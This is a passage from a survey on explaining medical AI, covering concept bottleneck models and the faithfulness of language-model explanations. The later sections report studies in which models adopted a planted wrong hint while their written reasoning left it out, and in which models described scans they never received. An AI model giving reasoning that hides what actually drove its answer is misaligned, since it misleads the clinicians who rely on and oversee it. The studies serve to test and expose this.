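- **Sequential training** fits *g* first and then fits *f* to *g*'s scores, so *f* can adjust to the errors *g* usually makes.
- **Joint training** fits both parts together by minimising a combined error:

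$$L = L_Y\bigl(f(g(x)),\,y\bigr) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\bigl(g_j(x),\,c_j\bigr)$$

Here *y* is the correct diagnosis, *c*ⱼ is the expert's value for finding *j*, *L*_Y is the error in the diagnosis and *L*_Cⱼ is the error in that finding. λ sets how much the errors in the findings count. If λ is close to zero, the result is an ordinary network in which some numbers are named after clinical findings but need not match them. If λ is very large, the result approaches sequential training.

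### Grading arthritis from knee X-rays

Koh and colleagues tested the method on X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study of people who have knee osteoarthritis or a high risk of it. The data covered 4,172 patients and 36,369 observations, each of one knee at one visit. Radiologists had graded the severity of the arthritis, and the researchers converted these grades to a four-level scale from 0 to 3. The radiologists had also recorded the ten findings that the model used, which describe bone spurs, narrowing of the joint space and sclerosis (hardened bone) at different sites in the knee.

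The table gives the typical error (root mean square error) on 11,320 observations of patients who were not in the training data. It gives errors for the grade in grade points and errors for the findings in standard deviations.

| Model | Error in the grade | Error in the findings |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 0.680 |
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 |

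Basing the diagnosis on ten findings did not reduce accuracy. The sequential model also matched the ordinary network's accuracy with about a quarter of the data. But knee grading suits this method unusually well, because radiologists use these same findings to assign the grade. When the researchers used 112 attributes to identify 200 bird species, all three models made more errors than the ordinary network, which misidentified 17.5% of photographs, compared with 19.9% for the joint model and about 24% for the other two.

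The way the knee data were recorded may also have helped. For patients who never reached a certain grade of arthritis, radiologists had recorded only the narrowing of the joint space, and the researchers filled in the other findings as zero. A zero for bone spurs could therefore mean that a radiologist found none or that the patient never reached that grade, so some of the findings contained information about the grade.

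The researchers then simulated a radiologist correcting the model by replacing its scores with the recorded findings. Correcting two findings cut the error in the grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independent model did best, as one would expect, since its second part had learned from recorded findings. The simulated corrections were right by definition, so a real radiologist's corrections would probably help less.

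One joint model got slightly worse when its findings were corrected. Its λ was set to 0.01, so training had given the findings little weight, and its scores no longer closely matched the findings they were named after. In another experiment, a simpler final step made corrections less effective, even though the grades and findings were about as accurate before correction. Koh and colleagues could not explain this. Evidently, accuracy alone isn't enough to predict how a model will respond when a doctor corrects it.

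In *Knee-xRAI*, Irfan, Khatim and colleagues (2026) built two versions of a system for the same task. The first computes the grade from 50 measurements of the joint space, spurs and sclerosis. Its agreement with the reference grades was 0.63 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The version they chose to deploy also feeds the whole X-ray into the final step, so the image can affect the grade without going through the findings. Its agreement was 0.84.

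The deployed version does use the measurements. Shuffling them between patients lowered agreement by 0.28, and zeroing the joint-space measurements cut the share of the most severe knees it recognised from 88% to zero. But zeroing all 50 measurements lowered agreement by only 0.10, so much of the grade must come directly from the image. The paper's claim that the system grounds every prediction in an auditable chain of findings is therefore too strong. If a doctor corrects a bone spur finding, the image's direct contribution to the grade stays the same.

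### How a score can carry more than its finding

Even without a bypass, the diagnosis can depend on information outside the listed findings. Suppose a jointly trained knee model displays any spur score between 0.6 and 0.8 as "bone spur probable", and that half the knees with this label have mild arthritis and half have severe arthritis. Joint space distinguishes the two groups, but it is not on the model's list of findings.

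| Knee | Spur score | What the doctor reads | Computed grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | Bone spur probable | Mild |
| B | 0.68 | Bone spur probable | Severe |

The spurs are equally visible in both knees. During training, the image network learned to give slightly higher spur scores to knees with a narrow joint space, and the final step learned to grade any knee with a spur score above 0.65 as severe. The doctor gets the same explanation for two different grades. Showing the exact numbers would hardly help, because the doctor would read 0.68 as slightly more confidence that a spur is present.

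This is leakage, which occurs when a concept score carries information beyond the finding it is named after and the diagnosis step can use that information. Leakage can also make a doctor's corrections introduce errors. If a doctor confirms both spurs and sets both scores to 1, the diagnosis step grades both knees as severe, and knee A's correct grade becomes wrong.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as the extra information that exact scores give about the diagnosis once the yes-or-no findings are known:

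$$I(y;\hat{c}\mid c) = H(y\mid c) - H(y\mid \hat{c},c)$$

Here *H* is the remaining uncertainty in bits, *c* is the yes-or-no finding and *ĉ* is the exact score. For the two kinds of knee, "spur: yes" leaves one bit of uncertainty, because mild and severe are equally likely. The exact score leaves none, so the leakage is one bit.

Joint training encourages such codes because they make the diagnosis more accurate. But *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) showed that scores can carry much more information than their concepts even when the concepts have nothing to do with the task. In one experiment, a model had to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones using only two concepts, "4" and "5". Yes-or-no answers for these concepts determine whether a digit is odd or even only if it is a 4 or a 5, but the exact scores also reflected other features of the digits.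 When the researchers used random concepts instead, leakage increased with the number of concepts.

*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) gives a simple reason. Scoring an image compresses it into a few numbers that preserve some of its structure. For example, a 9 may score higher for "4" than a 0 does because it looks more like a 4. A final step trained on the scores can use such differences even if nothing in the image network's training encouraged them.

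Developers can prevent this by passing only yes-or-no findings to the final step, but that also discards uncertainty about findings such as a faint bone spur. They can also train the final step independently, so that it can't learn a code hidden in the scores.

*TRACE* (2026) describes a model that assesses how brain tumours respond to treatment. When a doctor corrects one finding, the model uses fixed rules to update related ones. The paper proves that image features can reach the model's final step only through the findings. This rules out a bypass like the one in Knee-xRAI, but the predicted findings could still carry extra information. The paper says only that the design reduces that risk.

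### Measuring leakage

Newer measures separate leakage about the diagnosis from leakage between findings. Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, use two formulas developed by Parisini and colleagues:

$$\text{CTL} = \frac{\max\bigl(0,\; I(s_i;y)-I(t_i;y)\bigr)}{H(y)}, \qquad \text{ICL} = \frac{\max\bigl(0,\; I(s_i;s_j)-I(t_i;t_j)\bigr)}{\sqrt{H(s_i)\,H(s_j)}}$$

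*I* is the information that two quantities share, *s*ᵢ is the model's score for finding *i*, and *t*ᵢ is the true value of that finding. In the knee example, every knee has a spur, so the true finding gives no information about the grade. The score gives all of the one possible bit, so concept-task leakage (CTL) is 1, its maximum. Inter-concept leakage (ICL) is above zero when two scores share more information than the true findings do, for instance when the spur score tracks sclerosis more closely than real spurs do.

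Moreau and colleagues tested a jointly trained model that classifies news articles. Concepts that the model detected poorly leaked more about the task, and the two kinds of leakage tended to occur together. It would be worth checking whether this also holds for medical images. However, *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that even accurately detected concepts can leak information. The paper proposes testing for leakage by predicting the diagnosis from only the least relevant concepts. If the model's scores for those concepts predict the diagnosis better than the concepts' true values do, information has leaked into the scores.

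These measures of leakage can also mislead. Parveen and Zia (2026), in *Certified, Not Explained*, examined a common one, the Oracle Impurity Score, on five versions of a lung-nodule model. More than half of the squared score came from how poorly each finding's own numbers predicted that finding, which isn't leakage.

A leakage figure also depends partly on how much detail the experts recorded in their labels. If radiologists record spurs only as present or absent, a score that rises with the size of the spur will count as leaking, although most doctors would say that size is part of the finding.

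### The case for benign leakage

Most researchers regard leakage as a defect to remove. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that lists of concepts are rarely complete, and that a model with an incomplete list can be too inaccurate to use if it has no leakage. For example, without leakage, a model cannot reliably recognise reptiles if "scales" is not on its list. Doctors may likewise be unable to list everything in an X-ray that is relevant to a diagnosis.

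In this account, leakage is benign if it meets two conditions:

$$I(Y;R\mid C)\approx I(Y;X\mid C), \qquad I(Y;\bar{C}_i\mid R_i,\hat{C}_{-i})\approx I(Y;C_i\mid C_{-i})$$

*X* is the image, *Y* is the diagnosis and *C* is the set of true findings. The model's representation of each finding, *Ĉ*ᵢ, has a part that a correction changes, *C̄*ᵢ, and a remainder, *R*ᵢ. The subscript −*i* means all findings except *i*. The first condition, sufficiency, requires the remainders together (*R*) to contain all the information in the image that is relevant to the diagnosis but missing from the findings. The second, localisation, requires *C̄*ᵢ to contain everything that finding *i* adds to the diagnosis.

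To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training penalty for errors that remain after every finding is set to its true value. The main test used bird photographs and only 22 attributes. An independently trained model identified 47.6% of the birds. A hybrid model, with 500 unnamed numbers beside the 22 attribute scores, identified 73.3%. It predicted the attributes about as well, and its accuracy still improved when they were corrected. On average, 4.3 of the hybrid model's five most heavily weighted inputs for each species were also in the independent model's top five, nearly as many as the 4.5 shared by two training runs of the independent model.

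This is good evidence that a model with leakage can respond sensibly to corrections, but weaker evidence that the displayed findings explain the diagnosis. The unnamed numbers account for about 26 percentage points of accuracy, and comparing the five largest weights doesn't show how much 500 smaller ones add up to. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a partial explanation from an accurate model is better than the same explanation from an inaccurate one. That may be right, but the doctor needs to know when an explanation is partial. The hybrid's final step adds up weighted inputs, so software could display the total contribution of the unnamed numbers on a separate line.

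In October 2026, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, proved in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* that a correction can do any amount of harm even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency almost holds.

Correcting a finding does not change the remainder, so the new grade can be wrong. Suppose a knee model often misses spurs on underexposed X-rays and has learned to compensate by adding a point to the grade of any underexposed image. When a doctor corrects a missed spur, the grade rises by a point, but the compensating point remains, so the model counts the spur twice.

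Doctors are also unlikely to check every finding, so partial corrections matter most. Verghese and colleagues trained bird models on 80 different lists of 50 attributes and corrected the attributes one at a time, in 512 random orders. Even with Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty, in 91% of the orders the average error was at some point higher than with no corrections. Adding a second penalty, for any single correction that increased the error, reduced this to 51%. It also cut the largest increase in error by 93% and hardly changed the models' accuracy.

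### Why a model that ignores corrections looks safe

Correcting a finding can test an explanation. If a diagnosis depends on a finding, changing the finding should change the diagnosis, at least for some patients. The tester only changes a number, so this test doesn't need filler to replace deleted parts of an image, as a removal test does. A doctor could run it at the bedside with software that allows editing.

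If changing a score changes the diagnosis, the final step uses that score, but the score may still not represent its finding. Lowering knee B's spur score would change its grade even though the score contains information about the joint space. A stricter test is whether replacing scores with correct values improves the diagnosis across many patients. Researchers then need a measure of improvement, and the number of harmful corrections is a poor one.

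Suppose a breast lesion is benign, and three models each estimate a 60% probability that it is. A doctor makes two separate corrections, each starting from that 60%. In the most responsive model, correcting the margin raises the probability to 80%, and correcting the calcifications lowers it to 50%. The second model's log-odds shift half as far, and the third model's don't change. The loss is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability of the right answer, so lower is better. Harm is the average increase in loss over the two corrections, and gain is the average decrease.

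| Response to corrections | Harm | Gain | Average loss afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.091 | 0.144 | **0.458** |
| Half | 0.043 | 0.084 | 0.470 |
| None | **0** | 0 | 0.511 |

The model that does not respond to the doctor's corrections causes the least harm, but its predictions after correction are the worst. The three results follow because the loss after correction equals the starting loss plus harm minus gain.

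A model's measured harm can also be lower because its initial prediction was worse. If the first model had started at 50% instead of 60%, correcting the calcifications would have left it at 50% and counted as harmless.

In *When Lower Harm Misleads* (November 2026), Lai, Yue and colleagues found both effects in trained models. Their audit compared two kinds of training on three collections of breast ultrasound images. Expert readers had described each lesion in six fields based on BI-RADS, the standard vocabulary for breast imaging. Mean-case training minimises the average loss over the possible sets of corrections. Worst-case training, which sounds safer, minimises the loss after the least helpful set.

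They trained models on each collection, each pair and all three together, then tested each combination of training data on all three collections, which gave 21 comparisons. To isolate the response to corrections, they gave both kinds of model the mean-case model's starting prediction. In all 21 comparisons, worst-case training reduced harm but reduced gain by more, so predictions after correction were worse. The table gives the changes for models trained and tested on the same collection.

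| Collection | Harm removed | Gain lost | Increase in loss after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private hospital images | 0.0081 | 0.0173 | 0.0092 |
| BUSI647 | 0.0202 | 0.0390 | 0.0188 |
| BUS-BRA | 0.0390 | 0.0731 | 0.0340 |

In one benign case that the researchers present as typical, correcting the shape or margin helped the worst-case model only about half as much as the mean-case model. Correcting the calcifications hurt both about equally. A developer who picked the model with less harm would also have fixed fewer wrong diagnoses, by 0.7 to 3.4 percentage points of all cases, after two corrections each.

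Lai and colleagues also repeated the bird experiment with Verghese and colleagues' new penalty. The penalty again reduced the largest harm for all 80 lists of attributes, but it also raised the loss for all 80, and most of that increase was present before any correction. Shrinking an unpenalised model's response to about 13% of its normal size gave the same reduction with a lower loss. The penalty left fewer orders with any harm (45%, against 61% for the shrunken model), so it does more than weaken the response. Still, much of its apparent success seems to come from models that respond less and start from worse predictions.

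The 21 breast comparisons share images and models, so they are not 21 independent results. In a separate group of 146 BUS-BRA cases, the difference was in the same direction but could have been due to chance. Because of the shared starting point, the audit compares responses to corrections rather than the models a hospital would use. Before any correction, the worst-case models had slightly higher AUROCs when tested on the collection they were trained on.

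The models also predicted findings poorly. On BUS-BRA, always guessing the most common value would have been more accurate than the models for every field. Worst-case training did more harm than good only where the models predicted findings badly, so the result might not hold for a better model. But doctors would most need to correct models that predict findings badly.

### Concept layers added to finished models

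Many collections of medical images have no recorded findings, and recording them takes experts' time. Developers can instead take a trained network, leave its weights unchanged and train a concept layer on its internal activations. Tushar and colleagues built their lung-nodule models this way, using two CT encoders.

Koh and colleagues used simple linear formulas to estimate clinical findings from the internal values of an ordinary knee network. The estimates correlated with the radiologists' findings at 0.72, compared with 0.84 for the bottleneck models. The researchers also could not change an estimate inside the network and observe the effect on the grade, so the estimates showed what information the network contained but not whether the grade depended on it. Developers can make the grade depend on the estimates by adding a new final step that uses only them, but an estimate may still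 not measure the finding it is named after.

High accuracy is no evidence that a concept layer added to a network means anything. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) showed this in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* by replacing the concept layer with random combinations of the network's internal numbers. On everyday photographs, accuracy rose with the number of combinations and came close to that of layers with real concept names. With enough random combinations, the final step can reconstruct the original numbers and classify the image as before.

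The researchers identified two common causes of bad concept scores. Developers may train a model to recognise a concept using images unlike those in the task, or they may have another AI model label the images and reproduce its systematic errors. To detect the problem, the researchers used artificial pictures of coloured, patterned shapes. They replaced the learned final step with the true rule linking concepts to the 36 classes.

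| How the layer learned its concepts | Concept accuracy on the task | Learned final step | True rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, images from the task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The same, with 25% random label errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Correct labels, very different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Labels from the AI model Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

Every layer appeared perfect when the final step was learned. When the final step used the true rule instead, the layer trained on Grounding DINO's labels did little better than guessing, which would be right about 3% of the time. Random errors did almost no damage because they tended to cancel out.

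The shapes were unfamiliar to Grounding DINO, so it might label ordinary photographs better. A labelling model trained mostly on photographs could also label medical images poorly, though this study did not test any. A hospital rarely has an exact rule for getting from findings to a diagnosis, but it could train a final step on findings that radiologists recorded for a small sample, as in independent training. If accuracy falls sharply when that step receives the layer's scores instead, the layer's names for the findings are probably wrong.

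### A proof about hidden parts of a CT scan

Naming a finding doesn't show where in the image it came from. Parveen and Zia's lung-nodule model, published in November 2026, offers a partial solution, with a proof. It divides a CT slice around the nodule into 64 patches. A gate gives each patch a weight from 0 to 1, and closes about two thirds of them by setting their weight to 0. The model uses the remaining patches to score six findings, including spiculation and margin, and computes the probability of malignancy from those six scores.

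The image network is a Mamba block, which processes patches in order and keeps a running summary. A number called the step size controls how much each patch changes the summary. Parveen and Zia show that a patch with a step size of zero can still influence the output, though researchers often assume it cannot. Before updating the summary, the network blends each patch with the three before it, so a patch's content can reach the output through later patches.

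Their model therefore multiplies each patch by its gate before the blending, and gives closed patches no weight when it computes the findings. Closed patches are multiplied by zero, so once the gates are fixed, they can't affect a finding, whatever the step size.

The researchers checked the proof on 15 trained versions of the model. They held the gates fixed and replaced the closed patches with extreme noise or with air. The logits (log-odds) of the findings and the diagnosis changed by exactly 0 in every version. When the researchers removed one of the required conditions, the largest changes were between 4.1 and 6.7. A change of 4.1 would move a probability from 50% to 98%. Anyone with access to the model's internals can repeat this check to settle whether the closed patches affect the output, which no removal test on an ordinary network can do.

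The gates did not reduce accuracy. On 764 nodules, the AUROC was 0.8425 with gates and 0.8428 without. However, the gated model had an advantage in training, because it received outlines of the nodules for half the patients. Without those outlines, its AUROC was 0.804.

Unlike in the knee experiment, the bottleneck itself lowered performance. The same kind of network reached 0.869 when it predicted malignancy directly. A convolutional network's score fell from 0.908 to 0.845 when the researchers added the bottleneck, but a vision transformer's score barely fell.

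The proof does not make the mask (the pattern of open and closed patches) an explanation of the diagnosis. Parveen and Zia retrained the model with shuffled findings and diagnoses but kept the real nodule outlines. The retrained model predicted malignancy no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.48. Yet its masks matched the original model's as closely (0.993, where 1 is identical) as the masks of two properly trained models matched each other (0.992). The model had learned from the outlines where nodules are, and the masks showed little else. Separate gates for each finding also failed the test, so a map labelled "spiculation" would not show what the model used to score spiculation.

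The proof holds for a given mask but doesn't cover how the model selects that mask. The gates depend on the image, so a hidden patch may still have helped determine the mask, and changing a closed patch can open it. In an earlier version without the outlines, the researchers replaced the closed patches with air and had the model recompute its gates. Every closed patch opened, and the logits of the findings changed by 0.445 on average.

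The proof doesn't show which of the open patches mattered most. Three post-hoc methods ranked patches better than the gate did in a deletion test, which suggests using them inside the mask. The proof also doesn't make the findings accurate. The model's scores correlated with radiologists' ratings at only 0.40, compared with 0.51 for the convolutional and transformer versions.

Corrections had mixed effects. Replacing five of the six scores with radiologists' ratings raised the average AUROC to 0.893, but replacing the sixth lowered it slightly. In one of the five test groups, the model did better with its own scores than with the radiologists', for example 0.876 against 0.856 in one training run. Either leakage or an unusual set of ratings could explain this, but Parveen and Zia could not determine which was responsible.

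## Written explanations from language models

A concept bottleneck model can display only the findings its developers listed in advance. A language model can explain a diagnosis in ordinary sentences and refer to anything in the patient's record. Its explanation is easy to read, but is less closely tied to the diagnosis than a heat map or a readable model.

A language model's written explanation is more output from the network that produced the answer. Grad-CAM, by contrast, computes its map from the network's gradients, and the terms of the additive pneumonia model are the calculation itself. Training rewards a language model for text that resembles the training examples or that people rate highly, whether or not the text describes how the model reached its answer. A model might diagnose pneumonia from a phrase typical of exam questions and then attribute the diagnosis to fever and a cough,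 because explanations of pneumonia usually mention them.

A rationale that the model writes after its answer cannot have influenced that answer. When the model writes its reasoning first, which researchers call a chain of thought, the reasoning becomes part of the input for generating the answer and may influence it, but only a test can show whether it does.

### Checking the record and checking the model

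Suppose a model's written explanation cites a creatinine of 4.1 mg/dL as evidence of kidney failure. A clinician can look up the value in the patient's record and judge whether the inference makes medical sense, but neither check shows that the creatinine affected the model's answer. To find that out, someone has to change the value and run the model again. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) makes the same point about grading medical reasoning with checklists, which lets researchers verify what a model wrote but not why it wrote it.

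*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines a simple test. The tester changes one factor in the prompt and checks whether the model's decision changes. The model's explanation passes if it mentions a factor that changed the decision or leaves out one that didn't. A hospital can run this test without access to the model's internals, but the test covers only the factors the tester thinks to change.

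### Planting a wrong hint

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models on 100 questions from MedQA, a collection of medical licensing questions. It then repeated each question with an added line stating that one of the wrong options was correct. The models had to give two to four sentences of reasoning before the answer.

| Model | Correct without the hint | Correct with the wrong hint | Answers that changed | Rationales that mentioned the hint |
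|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 72% | 0 of 100 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89% | 20% | 77% | 51 of 100 |
| Gemini Pro 2.5 | 87% | 13% | 82% | 0 of 100 |

The researchers counted mentions by searching for phrases such as "based on the hint", so they may have missed subtler ones. Claude chose the hinted option about 80% of the time whether or not its rationale mentioned the hint. Mentioning the hint didn't improve the answer, but it would have shown readers where the answer probably came from.

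*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to tests of this kind, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint, since a few sentences can't include every influence on an answer. But here the hint was usually the decisive influence, and a doctor reading one of these rationales would have seen only medical arguments for the wrong option. In a hospital, a comparable hint might be a referral letter that names the wrong diagnosis.

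Afolabi and colleagues also had the models quote the phrase in the question that supported each step of their reasoning, then blanked out the quoted phrases one at a time. The answer changed for only 10% to 12% of the steps. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) reports a similar test with six models and 150 questions, in which removing a clinical concept the model had cited changed the answer 23.3% of the time.

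These low figures are weaker evidence than the hint test. Exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so a doctor might also give the same answer with one clue missing. In one example, Afolabi and colleagues blank out a baby's "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still says that bacterial infections have put him in hospital several times. Bolla and colleagues found that removing a concept changed the answer less often when the model had been right (21%) than when it had been wrong (40%). They suspect that the correct answers came from shortcuts, but redundant clues might also explain the difference.

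### Changing a detail about the patient

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) edited medical questions by swapping "mild" for "severe", reversing a finding such as fever, or changing the patient's age or sex. They tested 14 models and examined the reasoning text of 11, all openly available and with at most 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The table shows the results of these edits. Two of its figures, 7.6% and 16.6%, follow from the others by subtraction.

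| | Answer unchanged | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the edit | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning does not mention the edit | 72.9% | 16.6% |

Xu and colleagues treat the 72.9% as their main evidence that the reasoning is disconnected from the question. But most of those cases would pass under the definition above, because the text left out a detail that made no difference to the answer. Two clinicians also reviewed 197 edited questions and found that the unchanged answer was still defensible for 98.5% of them.

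The right-hand column is more worrying because when an edit changed the answer, the reasoning mentioned the edit only about 15% of the time. The detection software tended to overcount mentions, so the true figure may be lower.

Sometimes the rationale contradicted the question. When the researchers changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness", one model still wrote about the acute form and recommended the same drug. A clinician could catch this error by comparing the rationale with the question, without access to the model.

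Two further experiments suggest that the reasoning had little influence on the answers. Deleting or altering steps left the typical model's accuracy almost unchanged, and asking for an answer without any reasoning did not lower it. Xu and colleagues call the reasoning "decorative". As they acknowledge, this is a weaker claim than calling it unfaithful, since text can describe how a model reached an answer even if it didn't help produce that answer. All the questions were multiple-choice, so the reasoning might matter more when a model has to work out a treatment plan.

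Other evidence favours self-explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations help other models predict how it will answer an altered case. An explanation may thus be informative on average and still omit the reason for a particular diagnosis.

Some rationales make a prediction that a clinician can test directly. A model might write that it would have rated a patient low-risk if their blood pressure had been 110. Anyone who can edit the input can enter 110 and see whether the rating changes. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) checked such explanations by running the models again, and concluded that the explanations gave little insight into where the models' decisions change.

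### Describing images that aren't there

Removing an image can give clearer evidence, because a model cannot have based its answer on a scan it never received. In *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?*, Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues (2025) took 60 questions from the Italian state medical exam that they judged to require an image and replaced each image with a blank one.

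| Model | Accuracy with the image | Accuracy with a blank image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.0% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 83.7% | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 55.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.8% | 77.2% |

The researchers take GPT-4o's large drop as a sign that it relied most on the images. But they also say the drop came largely from refusals to answer, so it may mainly show that GPT-4o was more cautious.

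All four models sometimes described findings in the blank images. When given a blank image instead of an electrocardiogram, GPT-5-mini reported a slow heart rate with the upper chambers beating faster than the lower ones, and correctly diagnosed complete heart block. It had presumably inferred the diagnosis from the written case. If an upload failed in a hospital, a doctor might check a description like this against the real recording and find that it matched, even though the model had never received the recording.

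In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from questions in 20 categories, including medicine. The commercial models they tested confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time on average. On six standard benchmarks, four commercial models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without images.

A model may warn that an image is blank or missing and still give a diagnosis. In *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026), a model noted the blank image on 35 of 60 questions but declined to answer only four to six. *Hearsay* (2026) describes responses that acknowledge the missing image in the reasoning but still fill in the diagnosis field. Hospital software that stored only that field would lose the warning.

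*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) swapped each chest X-ray for another patient's and asked the same yes-or-no question about a finding. The swap was needed because a model's answers without an image don't show how much it uses one when it has it. Four of the eight systems tested clearly used the image, but even these kept about half of their originally correct answers when the correct answer for the new X-ray was the opposite. The study didn't examine written rationales, but a rationale that cited the X-ray as the basis for one of those unchanged answers would be hard to believe.

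### Turning a prediction model's scores into a report

Developers can also have a separate model make the prediction and a post-hoc method score its inputs, so that the language model only puts the scores into words. Readers can then check the text against the scores. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (Kamalov, 2026) evaluated this arrangement for patients who have not had every test.

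The prediction model estimates whether someone with mild cognitive impairment will develop Alzheimer's dementia within 36 months. It uses age and other basic facts, memory and thinking tests, an MRI scan, a PET scan for amyloid protein, spinal fluid measurements and a genetic test. Kamalov used data from 307 participants in a long-running US study who had all of this information, 91 of whom developed dementia. Kamalov hid every possible combination of the MRI, PET, spinal fluid and genetic results, ran the model, then restored the hidden results to see how the prediction changed.

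The first errors appeared before any language model was involved. SHAP-style scores gave credit to tests the patient had never had. The study measures this "phantom attribution" as a share of all the credit:

$$\text{phantom share} = \frac{\sum_{k \in M} |\varphi_k|}{\sum_{k} |\varphi_k|}$$

Here *φ*ₖ is the score for test *k*, and *M* is the set of missing tests. In an invented case, the scores are 0.15 for cognition, 0.08 for MRI, 0.02 for age and 0.05 for a PET scan that nobody performed. The phantom share is 0.05/0.30, or 17%.

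Kamalov compared five ways of handling missing tests, such as filling in the average value or leaving the test out of the calculation. The average phantom share ranged from 12% to 23%, and reached 28% to 45% when all four tests were missing. Filling in averages appeared to reduce the share to zero, but only when the baseline for the scores was also an average patient. With a different baseline, the share was 18%, so the figure means little unless the developer states the baseline.

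Some of this credit may be legitimate. If doctors order PET scans for particular kinds of patient, the model can use the absence of a scan as information. A faithful report would then list the scan's *absence* as a factor in the prediction. The study could not separate this effect from credit given to made-up values.

Four language models then wrote 51,200 short reports for memory-clinic physicians, based on 40 of the participants. Three were Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and the fourth was Claude Sonnet 5.5. The reports could include claims about whether a missing test would change the prediction. Kamalov counted a change of at least 10 percentage points as real.

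| Instructions to the language model | Missing tests named, Qwen | Missing tests named, Sonnet | Right about a missing test's effect, Qwen | Right about a missing test's effect, Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of missing tests | 48% | 90% | 39% | 17% |
| List of missing tests | 88% | 88% | 27% | 6% |
| List and a fixed template | 85% | 95% | 41% | 82% |
| Template, with checking and revision | 84% | 95% | 69% | 99.9% |

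Listing the missing tests also cut the share of the Qwen models' claims that cited a missing test as evidence, from 2.1% to 0.1%. But the list didn't help the models predict what a missing test would do, because the scores don't contain that information. In the last row, software compared each claim with the restored result and sent wrong claims back for revision, up to three times.

The 99.9% figure therefore depends on having the hidden result. If a patient has never had a PET scan, the clinic has no result to restore. It could run the model with several plausible PET results, as Kamalov suggests, but this would show only which results would change the prediction.

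The other percentages are also less impressive than they look. Restoring a test made a real difference in only 26% of the cases the Qwen models wrote about. Always writing that the test wouldn't matter would have been right about 74% of the time, more often than the Qwen models were even with checking. For Sonnet, the same answer would have been right about 83% of the time, roughly matching its score with the template.

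Both the Qwen models and Sonnet seem to have mostly overstated the value of missing tests, based on the counts in Kamalov's study, although Kamalov concludes that Sonnet understated it. In roughly 450 of its wrong claims, Sonnet said that a test would matter when it didn't, and in only about 90 it made the opposite mistake. The more likely harm is therefore an unnecessary scan or lumbar puncture.

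The automatic checker missed most claims about the direction of an effect. It was supposed to catch the wrong ones, such as a report that a test result lowered the risk when its score had raised it. In a sample of reports, another language model found 8,615 direction claims, while the checker had picked out only 120 claims about direction or ranking. By that model's count, 12% to 14% of the Qwen models' direction claims were wrong, whether or not the checker was used, compared with almost none of Sonnet's.

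In a separate set of 50 Qwen reports, 27 contained a wrong direction or a false statement about the patient, such as the wrong sex, and the checker flagged none of them. A language model drafted the error annotations and one physician confirmed them all, which is weaker evidence than independent annotations by two people. A clinician could catch the wrong sex by checking the record, but would need the scores to catch a wrong direction.

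The instructions also caused a new error. In 3% of the reports on patients with no missing tests, a Qwen model wrote that some available information was missing. This error was most common when the model was prompted to name what was missing, and it never occurred with the template, which had a field the model could fill with "none".

All of these checks compare the report with the prediction model. They do not show whether the model's predictions about dementia are correct, and the study did not test whether the reports help physicians.

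### Building a language model that can be checked

The company Guide Labs tries to make a language model's own computation easier to explain. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for a faithful attribution. An attribution is a set of scores for how much each part of the input, or each concept inside the model, contributed to the output.

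The first condition is agreement. The scores must predict what happens when someone changes the model's input or internal values:

$$|\Delta \ell_y - \hat{\Delta}\ell_y| \le \xi$$

Here Δℓ is the observed change in the score for output word *y*, Δ̂ℓ is the change that the attribution predicts, and ξ is the permitted error. The second condition, validity, requires that training prepared the model for such changes. The black patches in the breast MRI study didn't meet it. Madsen and colleagues say that chains of thought don't meet the agreement condition, because training doesn't link the text to the computation.

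Their model, Steerling-8B, meets the agreement condition for concepts with an additive step much like the one in the pneumonia model. Just before choosing a word, it computes each candidate's score as a sum of contributions from named concepts, plus a remainder:

$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y)$$

In an invented example, the score for "pneumonia" is 2.0, the sum of 1.2 from "infection", 0.5 from "chest imaging" and a remainder of 0.3. Removing "infection" at this step must lower the score to 0.8, so anyone with access to the model can test the attribution exactly. To meet the validity condition for inputs, the model was trained to fill in hidden words, so hiding a word to measure its effect produces an input like those used in training.

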